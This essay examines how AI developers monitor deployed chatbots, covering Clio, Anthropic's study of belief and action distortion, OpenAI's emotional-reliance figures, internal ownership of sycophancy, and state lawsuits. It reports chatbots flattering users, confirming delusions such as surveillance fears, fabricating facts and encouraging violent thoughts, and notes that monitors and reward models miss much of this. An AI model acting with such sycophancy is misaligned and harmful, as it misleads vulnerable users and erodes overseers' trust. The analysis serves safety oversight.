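OpenAI would rather monitor persuasion after release than test for it beforehand. That works only if monitoring can detect problems, and user complaints reveal few of them. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Something went wrong in 63% of them, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no clear sign of a problem. A monitor that relied on complaints, corrections or annoyance would have caught only 12%. In one common pattern, the model gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

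The 79% may overstate the problem. Most of the conversations had only one request, and the most common type of failure was a conversation that ended abruptly, which might also happen when a user is satisfied. In conversations with more than one request, the silent share was 50%. Newer models failed much less often on 2,000 of the same requests. Most of their failures were also silent, but no users saw the new answers, so none could react.

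### How Clio works

To find errors that users don't report, a company has to examine the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for analyzing conversations without having staff read them. Suppose the tenant's question about her deposit is in the sample. A model first answers set questions about the conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Clio turns each answer into an embedding and groups similar ones. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary, perhaps "Questions about rental deposits". Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start at legal advice and work down to deposits.

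Clio also discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes summaries that still contain private information. In a test on almost 20,000 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the categories with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Grouping conversations by topic can bring together thousands of users who asked the same question, which counting flags by account can't do. But a group called "Questions about rental deposits" doesn't show whether the answers were right. Someone has to examine the model's behavior as well as the user's request.

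The safety work in the 2024 paper focused mostly on users' behavior. Anthropic used Clio to find networks of spam accounts, watch for election misuse and check its misuse classifiers. For these runs, Anthropic dropped the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorized staff could trace results back to accounts.

### Rating Claude's influence on its users

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to analyze about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for cases where Claude might distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Suppose a woman asks Claude about her marriage. If Claude confirms without good grounds that her husband is a narcissist, it may distort her beliefs. If it tells her that protecting herself matters more than saving the marriage, it may replace her value judgment with its own.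 If it writes a breakup message and she sends it unchanged, her action may not reflect what she wants.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little bearing on these questions, such as purely technical ones. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of the three distortions in every remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, while confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information counts as severe.

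| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 77,000 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

The last column shows why a company might care about such low rates. If an assistant has 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 means about 77,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. The 100 million is an assumption, and Claude's rate may not hold for other assistants, which have different users and behave differently.

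The rates also depend on Opus's judgment. To check it, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, one for each of the three distortions and four risk factors such as emotional attachment. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, though random guessing would come within one level 62.5% of the time if the four levels were equally common.

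An error of one level can also greatly affect the count in the rarest category. Conversations with moderate potential to distort beliefs were about five times as common as severe ones. If Opus mistakenly rated one in ten of the moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up roughly half of the severe total. Errors in the other direction would hide severe cases, and in a separate test the screening step missed about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential. The rates are therefore better read as rough orders of magnitude.

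Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate of any topic, and in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk for people who ask for personal advice.

In the worst conversations about beliefs, Claude told users who thought they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Unfounded agreement was the most common way Claude risked distorting beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. This pattern may partly reflect which errors Opus can recognize. Opus was instructed to rely on its best judgment of expert consensus and not to research every claim exhaustively, so it could spot a model endorsing a conspiracy theory but might easily miss a wrong deposit deadline.

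### Potential and actual harm

A high rating for potential doesn't mean anyone came to harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk even when the doctor uses it well. The woman who sends Claude's message may have wanted to end her marriage and only needed help with the wording.

The researchers therefore also looked for signs that a distortion had affected the user, such as the user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample) and for actions in 0.018% (about 270). Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then told it things like "it wasn't me". They found no such cases for value judgments.

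They think these figures are probably a lower bound, because many people who regret following advice never return to the chat to say so. But they had only a handful of confirmed examples to check this part of the classifier against. The classifier also can't show what a user would have believed or done without Claude.

### A rise with no clear cause

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

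The rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers do not attribute it to either model. It took place over months, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. A shift toward riskier topics can't be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within those topics.

The mix of people giving feedback could also have changed. Suppose 1,000 ratings include 500 about basic failures, such as broken code, and 20 about conversations that might distort someone's beliefs. If a better model cuts the 500 to 250 and nothing else changes, the 20 rise from 2% of the ratings to 2.7%. Anthropic says sycophancy declined from one generation of Claude to the next, so the rise doesn't show that its models became more sycophantic.

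### Why approval can hide the harm

In the same feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average for all three distortions. A company that judged its model by user approval could therefore mistake harmful conversations for successes.

Suppose users approve of 85% of conversations that risk distorting someone's beliefs and 80% of all others. If the risky conversations grow from 1% to 5% of the total, overall approval rises slightly, from 80.05% to 80.25%. Anyone watching for a drop in approval would miss the problem.

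Many of these conversations may have done no harm, and people may have liked them because the advice was good. Users who leave ratings are also not representative of all users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer.

Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those in which users seemed to have acted against their own values got fewer thumbs-up ratings than average, partly because regret was one of the signs used to identify them. But those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs got more than average. Someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory may be grateful to the assistant for confirming it.

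Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would discourage such answers. They used a preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out harmful deference, such as requests to validate a claim, and generated 32 answers to each. They checked which answers the preference model scored highest.

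The share of distorting answers barely changed when Anthropic's preference model chose from more candidates. It should have fallen if the model reliably scored such answers lower. A hypothetical preference model that always avoided them did much better, so acceptable alternatives were often available. Anthropic's model didn't strongly favor distortion either, so it was less biased than the raw thumbs-up data would suggest. The prompts were artificial, and the grader sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference. Still, the result suggests that training for general good behavior may not remove this problem unless developers directly reward answers that avoid distortion.

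### OpenAI's estimates of emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers a related problem, users who become too attached to ChatGPT. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show potentially heightened emotional attachment. Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

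The closest figure for Claude is severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations (0.08%). ChatGPT's figure is about twice as high, but the two aren't directly comparable because ChatGPT's counts people rather than conversations and uses a different definition. Both figures describe the user's state, which can be a warning sign even when the model has behaved well.

OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure and that detecting enough of them means accepting some false alarms. Suppose the true share of users was 0.05%, and a detector caught 90% of those users but wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.145% of all users, almost three times the true share and very close to OpenAI's published figure. OpenAI does not give its detector's error rates on that page, so readers can't correct the figure for these errors.

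OpenAI also measured ChatGPT's side of these conversations. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory responses related to emotional reliance by about 80% in live use. The reduction alone doesn't show how common these responses still are, because that depends on the original rate. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult prompts found 42% fewer unsatisfactory ones than with GPT-4o, so the two percentages have different baselines. OpenAI expects its definitions and methods to change, so later figures may not be comparable with these.

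Averages may also hide a small group at greater risk. In earlier research with OpenAI, MIT Media Lab found that emotional engagement was rare and that, even among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, only a small group showed a lot of it. The two organizations also ran a month-long study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Heavy use may have contributed, or people already struggling may have used it more.

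### Chats that users donate

Outside researchers can read whole conversations if users share them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues obtained 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

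These logs can show how a relationship with a chatbot develops over thousands of messages, which a sample of single conversations can't. But the researchers sought out people who reported harm and kept only logs with evidence of delusions, so the logs can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. There was also no comparison group, so the study can't establish that sycophancy caused the delusions. An AI model labeled the messages, though its labels matched the researchers' labels almost as well as the researchers' labels matched each other.

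*DelusionEval* (2026) had current models write the next reply in 677 donated conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals. The newer models still showed behaviors associated with such spirals. A developer could run this test before release to help prevent similar harm, using real conversations that went wrong.

### What happens outside the conversation

All of these methods depend on what people write to a chatbot or choose to report later. Clio can't show whether the tenant missed her real deadline or the woman regretted leaving her husband. Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, so they could miss a user who grew more dependent over 50 chats, even if no single chat was alarming. Anthropic acknowledges the same weakness in its safeguards, which operate mainly on individual exchanges.

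These ratings wouldn't detect homogenization, because Opus could correctly rate every copy of the same reasonable argument as harmless. A company could use Clio's groups of similar questions to measure how much the answers resemble one another, but that wouldn't show whether users' views became more alike.

### Privacy and outside checks

Following people across months of conversations would catch more of these effects, but it would also mean storing more about their private lives. Even Clio's limited view has drawn privacy objections. In 2026 Anthropic hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from Clio's published results, and they identified nobody in two weeks. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that this audit doesn't settle the matter and that Clio's layered protections are insufficient without formal guarantees.

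The same protections make the results hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. The researchers chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome findings, but they never saw the conversations. Anthropic reviewed the results first and removed or edited a small share, mostly for describing ways around its safeguards. None of the three projects was designed to measure misinformation from the model.

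A badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and nobody can catch the mistake by reading the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Clio's summaries tend to exaggerate problems. For example, they may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore advises against using these summaries to estimate how common a harm is.

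That warning affects the disempowerment study's headline rates less, because they came from fixed severity scales that included "none", the approach Anthropic recommends. The study's finding that unfounded agreement was the most common way of distorting beliefs came from Clio's summaries, so it is less secure.

Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales, which would let OpenAI or Google rate their own users' conversations the same way. Readers could then compare the companies' results, although they would still have to trust each company's account of which conversations it sampled.

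## Which teams inside AI developers are responsible

If monitoring revealed that an assistant was giving tenants the wrong deadline for their deposits, someone would still have to act on it. A team could be responsible for the problem because it can change the model's training, system prompt or filters, because it measures the harm, because it can stop a release, or because it has to answer publicly when something goes wrong.

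These four powers are much less useful when different people hold them. In April 2025, testers noticed that GPT-4o seemed slightly off, but they could not stop the launch. A committee that can stop a launch has no basis for doing so if nobody gives it a measurement. A spokesperson who apologizes for a flattering model may not be able to fix it.

AI companies rarely publish organization charts, so most of the evidence comes from job ads, leaked memos and news about people leaving. Job ads describe what managers want from new staff, but not how much authority those staff will have. Reporters also write more about teams that break up than about teams that keep working. OpenAI gets the most coverage, which may make it look more disorganized than competitors that are no better run.

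### The people who shape ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI used to have one small team, Model Behavior, that clearly worked on sycophancy. It had about 14 researchers and contributed to every OpenAI model from GPT-4 to GPT-5. According to TechBriefly, it worked on reducing sycophancy and political bias. In August 2025, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the team would join the larger Post Training group and report to its leader, Max Schwarzer, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality* first reported. The team's founder, Joanne Jang, moved to a new project on ways of working with AI.

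Chen's reason was that a model's personality had become critical to its development. The job is awkward because staff who reduce flattery may hear mainly from customers who miss it. Around that time, OpenAI made GPT-5 less sycophantic than its predecessor, but many users found it cold. The company gave them back access to GPT-4o and made GPT-5 warmer, while saying that this had not increased sycophancy.

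The work continued after the move, but several teams now seem to share it. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, a job ad, describes a Personality & Model Behavior team that builds evaluations, reward models and training methods. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a similar OpenAI ad, describes a Model Experience team that shapes ChatGPT's default character. OpenAI's *Agent Post-Training, Personality* describes staff whose work includes whether a model "handles disagreement honestly". If ChatGPT gave up a correct deadline because the tenant doubted it, any of the three groups could be responsible for the mistake. That may not cause problems if they work closely together, but an outsider can't tell which of them would have to explain it.

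OpenAI's agent post-training group also works on hallucination, through factuality and "calibrated reasoning", which means matching a model's confidence to how often it is right. Another OpenAI ad, copied on the job site Teal as *Researcher, Agentic Post-Training*, includes building tests that help show whether a model is ready to ship, so post-training staff can both change the model and measure its errors. The Alignment Science team trains models to report their limitations honestly, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science*.

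The drawback is that these teams partly evaluate their own work, and some of their measures of success could reward flattery. The personality ad includes studying which behaviors create "trust, satisfaction, continued use, and successful outcomes", and Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that flattery would increase the first three. Companies should consider what their users like, but the people who balance users' approval against honesty should not be the only ones who check the result.

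### Misinformation disappears from a job ad

OpenAI's Model Policy team writes the rules for how models should respond in risky situations, and turns them into categories that researchers can use for training and testing. Andrea Vallone founded the team and, in her last year at the company, led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental distress. She joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

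An older version of OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* job ad listed "misinformation risks" and health among the team's key areas. Another version, apparently from 2025, listed "info-hazard risks" and mental health instead. An information hazard is usually something true that is dangerous to spread, such as instructions for making a pathogen, so it is close to the opposite of misinformation. The current version lists catastrophic risk, mental health, teen safety and multimodal safety, which covers media such as images and sound.

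Some people on the team may still work on misinformation, since the current ad is for a specialist in biological and chemical risks and lists only the team's key areas. Even so, misinformation is no longer important enough to mention to applicants, as it once was.

Mental health has become more prominent in the same period. The Decoder mentions suicides after conversations with chatbots, lawsuits from families and hearings in the US Senate. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave mental health and cybersecurity as examples of what a new "head of preparedness" would deal with (Fortune, 2025). This attention probably reduces sycophancy where it endangers vulnerable users. It does less for a tenant who hears from a chatbot that she was right to shout at her landlord, because she is not in distress and her case is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

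### Who could stop a launch

OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff many times. In 2023 it replaced its trust-and-safety division with three teams, Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). It disbanded Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI more intelligent than people, in May 2024, and another team, AGI Readiness, that October. In early 2026 it broke up its Mission Alignment team and moved the seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. These closures drew a lot of criticism, but they had little to do with wrong answers to tenants, since the disbanded teams mainly worked on advanced AI and the company's broader mission.

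In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left after two years in a job that had included model alignment and rule-based rewards. Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems. This was the second such move in less than two years, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

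A few weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. It told TNW that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, now described as head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that the two accounts largely agree on the arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams each handle a subject. They disagree on whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team. The three subjects OpenAI named do not include hallucination, sycophancy, persuasion or homogenization.

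A decision to stop a launch is more likely to come from the Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations on releases under the Preparedness Framework. In 2025 a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI had put "all governance" of safety under this group. Its chair was Sandhini Agarwal. MIT Media Lab's *How AI Chatbots Affect Our Social and Emotional Wellbeing* also credits her as a co-author of a study of how long-term chatbot use affects people. She therefore led the group that advised on releases and had also helped measure effects on ordinary users, an unusual overlap between two of the four powers. Agarwal left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

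In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the three bodies they identified as overseeing safety at OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council. Zico Kolter leads the Safety and Security Committee (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). OpenAI promised in May 2025 that hallucination or sycophancy could block a launch, but it is still unclear which of these bodies, if any, would decide that.

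### Who answers afterward

OpenAI publicly accounts for a model's behavior mainly through the safety report it publishes at launch. David Robinson, who wrote these reports for 12 launches, left the company in the fall of 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not careful enough and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his complaint as more about culture than missing rules. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

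A safety report can include a model's error rate without naming anyone responsible for reducing it. OpenAI seems to prefer not to assign responsibility to one person or team, at least for ethics. Chloé Bakalar, its ethics lead, left in July 2026 after less than a year. A person familiar with the role told the Financial Times that Bakalar had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and that nobody would replace her. A spokesperson said that AI ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" at OpenAI and that many research teams take part in it (Financial Times, *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*).

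Bakalar made a similar point at a conference, warning that no single person should be an AI developer's moral center. That is sensible advice about who should think about ethics, but a misled tenant or a regulator still wouldn't know whom to ask.

The table below shows who holds the four powers at OpenAI, based on public evidence. "Documented" means that a company publication or job ad describes people doing the work, and "partial" means that it describes people doing only some of the work. "Unknown" means that public evidence does not show who, if anyone, is assigned.

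| Harm | Change the model | Measure the harm | Stop a release | Answer publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Documented: post-training staff work on factuality | Documented: tests appear in the system cards | Partial: OpenAI promised it could block a launch, but the decision-maker and pass mark are unclear | Partial: results published, no named owner |
| Sycophancy | Documented: several personality and behavior teams | Partial: scores for GPT-5, no heading in the main safety chapters of the Astra card | Partial: the same promise | Partial: a frank account in 2025, no named owner |
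| Unintended persuasion | Partial: work on political bias | Partial: slant of answers, not change in opinions | Unknown | Partial: a published method for testing slant |
| Homogenization | Partial: one ad mentions "behavioral diversity" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Looking for an owner of homogenization

The phrase "behavioral diversity" comes from a job ad for OpenAI's agent personality team, in which the company seeks people who care about preserving it "rather than optimizing every model toward one narrow style". OpenAI wants this quality in candidates, but the duties in the ad don't include measuring variety. The phrase also concerns how models behave, and assistants with different personalities could still give a thousand people the same advice about their personal statements.

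OpenAI's Personality & Model Behavior team wants to tailor ChatGPT to each user, which might be another way to reduce sameness. If the team tailors only the tone, one voter may get a chatty answer about rent control and another a dry one, but both may still read the same six arguments. If the model also adapts the arguments to what each voter already believes, the answers will be more varied but also more sycophantic. A team that looked only at sameness or only at sycophancy could easily make the other worse and report an improvement.

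OpenAI's Trustworthy AI team may be the best fit. It studies how the company's models affect society and looks for ways to use the findings in designing them. The job ad *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* describes the team's aim as making "nebulous policy problems" measurable, and homogenization is one such problem. The ad mentions the effects of AI that seems human and ways for the public to influence models' values. It doesn't mention homogenization or persuasion, though the team's remit is broad enough to cover both.

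Even a well-equipped owner at OpenAI would control only part of the problem. Because different companies' models give similar answers, one company could make its assistant's answers more varied and barely change the range of ideas people encounter. It would also need to know how its competitors' models were answering. Companies therefore have good reason to share measurements, as their threat-intelligence teams already share the names of hostile websites.

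### Anthropic

Anthropic's public work on these harms is strongest on measurement because of Clio and the study by Sharma and colleagues. To Anthropic's credit, the researchers also published the finding that one of the company's own preference models did little to discourage distorting answers.

Other staff can change the model. A job ad for work on honesty, copied by the job site Hirebase, describes filtering training data for accuracy, building classifiers that detect likely hallucinations, and connecting models to verified information. The same person would create the honesty benchmarks, so the work of changing the model and measuring it is combined, as it is at OpenAI. The alignment team, where Vallone reports to Jan Leike, focuses on risks from the models themselves. Vallone's experience with emotional dependency is relevant to sycophancy. The staff who train Claude's character would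 be a natural choice to reduce flattery, since how a model disagrees with someone is part of its character.

Anthropic's safeguards staff mainly look for people who misuse Claude. They could report a false answer that turned up in an investigation, but they are unlikely to come across the tenant's.

None of this work identifies who must act when the researchers find a problem. If Sharma's team reported that a new Claude model confirmed twice as many delusions as the last one, someone at Anthropic would presumably take it seriously, but the study doesn't describe a rule requiring anyone to hold the model back. The company also doesn't name the person who decides what counts as failing its tests for false premises and for giving in under pressure. Clio could help measure homogenization, but no one is described as having that job.

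### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Responsibility at the other large developers is harder to trace, though some of their past decisions and mistakes give clues.

Google treats factual accuracy as a capability, which gives the people who build a model a reason to improve it, because they want the model to do well on published comparisons with competitors. However, a disappointing capability score does not normally stop a release. Google DeepMind's safety framework does include a threshold for manipulation, so somebody there must measure it and decide what to do, but the threshold concerns people who misuse a model.

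Microsoft's use of other companies' models makes responsibility harder to assign. After Bing's false answer about Boris Johnson, Microsoft could change the search results, the instructions or the filters, but OpenAI was better placed to change what the model had learned. Either company could reasonably have referred a user's complaint to the other. Many smaller companies now sell products built on someone else's model, and they face the same difficulty with less influence over the developer.

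Meta has released models such as Llama 3 for anyone to download. The power to stop a release matters more for these models, because a company can't remove a flattering model from other people's computers the way OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update. Before joining OpenAI, Bakalar spent six years at Meta, leading its AI ethics programs and applying their principles to Facebook and Instagram. Meta therefore gave someone broad responsibility for ethics in its products, but it's unclear from this role whether that person could delay a release.

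The Grok incidents of 2025 show the risk of letting too many people change a model. If xAI's explanations of the February and May incidents are right, individuals could alter what Grok told the public without anyone stopping them first. Those changes were deliberate, but a careless edit could have reached users the same way.

These clues don't show who at the four companies is responsible today for an assistant that flatters people or makes their views more alike. All four may have people working on these problems.

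### Inside the model team or outside it

OpenAI's reorganizations have revived a debate about where safety staff should work within the company. Chen wants them close to the research so that they have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. According to TNW, critics say that a safety team reporting to a research leader has less independence and less leverage to delay a product.

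There is a strong technical case for working on these harms from inside the model team. Sycophancy can start at several stages of training, and someone who helps design the reward can remove it months before the model is finished. An outside reviewer who sees only the finished model can do little except object. TNW adds that a central safety team may become a place where warnings "go to be filed", because its members don't build the systems.

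Independence matters most when fixing a problem would delay a release or make the product less popular. People who have spent months on a model want to see it released, and so do their colleagues and managers. If users prefer the flattering version, a researcher who objects to it will be arguing against the product's success as well as the team's schedule. Leike said on leaving OpenAI in 2024 that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Korbak and his co-authors fear that their own dismissal has made staff afraid to speak up. They deny leaking to the press and say their dealings with outsiders were within the mandates of their jobs. Their letter gives one side of a dispute and concerns catastrophic risks, but a researcher who is afraid to raise those is unlikely to object to sycophancy.

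As a rough comparison, suppose a company prepares 100 updates that would each make its model more sycophantic. Staff inside the model team fix 70 during training. They are reluctant to block a finished product, so they stop only 20% of the other 30, and 24 reach users. If an independent team instead sees the updates only at the end but blocks 60% of them, 40 reach users.

The comparison depends on how many updates the inside staff fix. If they fixed only 40, they would stop 12 of the remaining 60 and 48 would reach users, which is worse than the independent team's 40. If both arrangements were in place and the inside staff fixed 70 updates early, the independent team would block 18 of the remaining 30 and 12 would reach users. In practice it would probably block fewer, because the problems the inside staff miss are likely to be the subtle ones. If neither group measures a harm, as may be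 the case with homogenization, all 100 updates reach users under any arrangement.

There is little evidence on whether a team's place in the organization matters. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, before Model Behavior joined Post Training, so having a separate behavior team did not prevent it. But in August 2026, when safety already reported to research, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a critical threshold. TNW points out that the company did not say who made that decision. Having a written threshold may have mattered as much as anyone's place in the organization, and there is no comparable threshold for misleading people.

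### Three ways to assign ownership

The simplest remedy would be to make one person or team accountable for misinformation that comes from the model, perhaps a named executive, as state prosecutors have demanded. TNW's article on Preparedness argues for named owners in general, because regulators, reporters and the company's own staff can point to a named team after something goes wrong, whereas a process is hard to hold to account.

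An owner who could neither delay a launch nor get changes made to training would achieve little, and would mostly write memos and take blame. These jobs also change hands quickly. Bakalar stayed for less than a year, and Dylan Scandinaro ran Preparedness for about five months before moving to a narrower role. A year-long study of whether users' opinions shifted would have taken longer than either of them held the job. The responsibility should therefore belong to a position rather than a person, and whoever holds it should write down their findings and promises for their successor.

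A shared review board would be more stable. OpenAI already has one, the Safety Advisory Group, which could require a result for each of the four harms before a major release and record why it accepted a bad one. This would take little effort, and it would force someone to produce the measurements. But the board might, understandably, spend its time on weapons and cyberattacks and approve the sycophancy results without much discussion. Adding people who know the subject might help, but only if a bad result has some consequence. Otherwise the board would be signing off on tests that still only track the problem.

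Companies could also make trust and safety teams responsible for the model's own errors. These teams are used to working with live conversations, responding to incidents and publishing what they find. Their investigators already look for false content planted by propagandists, and could also report errors that nobody planted. But their usual remedy is to ban accounts, which doesn't correct a model. If they find the tenant's wrong deadline, they need someone in post-training who is required to respond, as engineers must respond to a report of a security flaw. Otherwise, the teams would identify more errors without getting them fixed.

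The four harms probably don't all need the same arrangement. Post-training teams already work on hallucination and sycophancy, so those two mainly need an independent check and a clear rule for stopping a launch, both of which a review board could provide. Persuasion and homogenization need research first, because a board can't judge results that nobody has produced. A company that took these two harms seriously would start by giving a small group of researchers access to conversations, money for surveys and the right to publish. It would also name the person who has to reply to the researchers.

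## Demands from regulators, prosecutors and courts

AI companies rarely say which of their staff are responsible when a model misleads people, and American prosecutors have started asking. On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can sue a company on behalf of residents. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general had sent the same companies a letter about chatbots having sexual conversations with children, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025). The December letter also covered adults and ordinary falsehoods.

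### What the letter demanded

The attorneys general define a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user". Taken literally, this covers every hallucination, including a wrong deadline for a tenant's deposit. They say a model is sycophantic when it "single-mindedly pursues human approval", and the rest of that definition follows OpenAI's description of its flattering GPT-4o update almost word for word. They also cite OpenAI's account of the update as evidence that developers know about the danger. Another company might conclude from this that it is safer to explain less when something goes wrong.

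The letter relies on general duties rather than a statute about sycophancy. Companies must warn users of risks, keep defective products off the market, avoid unfair or deceptive practices and protect children's privacy online. The attorneys general also call sycophancy a "dark pattern", a design that impairs people's ability to make their own choices. Most of these duties apply whether or not the company meant to mislead anyone, so they suit harms that arise without anyone trying to deceive.

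The letter makes 16 demands, and the easiest to meet would be naming executives responsible for these outputs. The attorneys general also want companies to test their models for sycophancy and falsehood before release, publish the results, and let outside auditors and researchers examine the models. If a company can't stem dangerous outputs, they want it to recall the product, as OpenAI effectively did with GPT-4o in 2025.

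Another demand, that companies separate revenue from safety decisions, would be harder to meet. Companies use the same thumbs-up ratings to keep customers and to train their models. Someone would have to decide whether making an assistant warmer is a commercial choice or a safety choice, when it is usually both.

The attorneys general also want companies to notify users who have received a potentially harmful false answer. To do this, a company would have to know that the answer was false, and it usually doesn't. If a company had 100 million conversations a day and identified such an answer in one of every 200, it would have to send 500,000 notices a day.

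### From the letter to the lawsuits

The letter asked for commitments by 16 January 2026. Companies' replies have mostly stayed private, but the states' next steps are public.

Florida, which had signed the letter, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Eleven days later OpenAI received a subpoena, which New York served for a coalition of 42 attorneys general, according to Stan (2026) in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of the subpoena's subjects, which includes user engagement, company policies and "model sycophancy". The states could therefore obtain internal records showing who knew about sycophancy and who could have acted on it. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively", according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe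 into possible user harm*.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Five of them (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia) had signed the December letter. The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI points to its protections for teenagers, including parental controls and break reminders. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to the company, though this average is little evidence about the few who use it for hours.

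The states' account of sycophancy has changed since the letter, which said that training on human ratings could make models sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". Florida and the eight states say OpenAI designed its assistant to be agreeable. That claim makes the company look more culpable but requires more evidence, because OpenAI could have wanted a pleasant assistant without wanting one that confirms delusions.

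### Ads and disclaimers

The October suits rest mainly on consumer-protection law, which bars companies from misleading people about what they sell. The states are following New Mexico's case against Meta, in which a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties and a judge later added $567 million in other relief. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said this kind of law lets her sue for all the Iowans who were hurt (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). This means a state can sue without waiting for an individual to discover a false answer and hire a lawyer.

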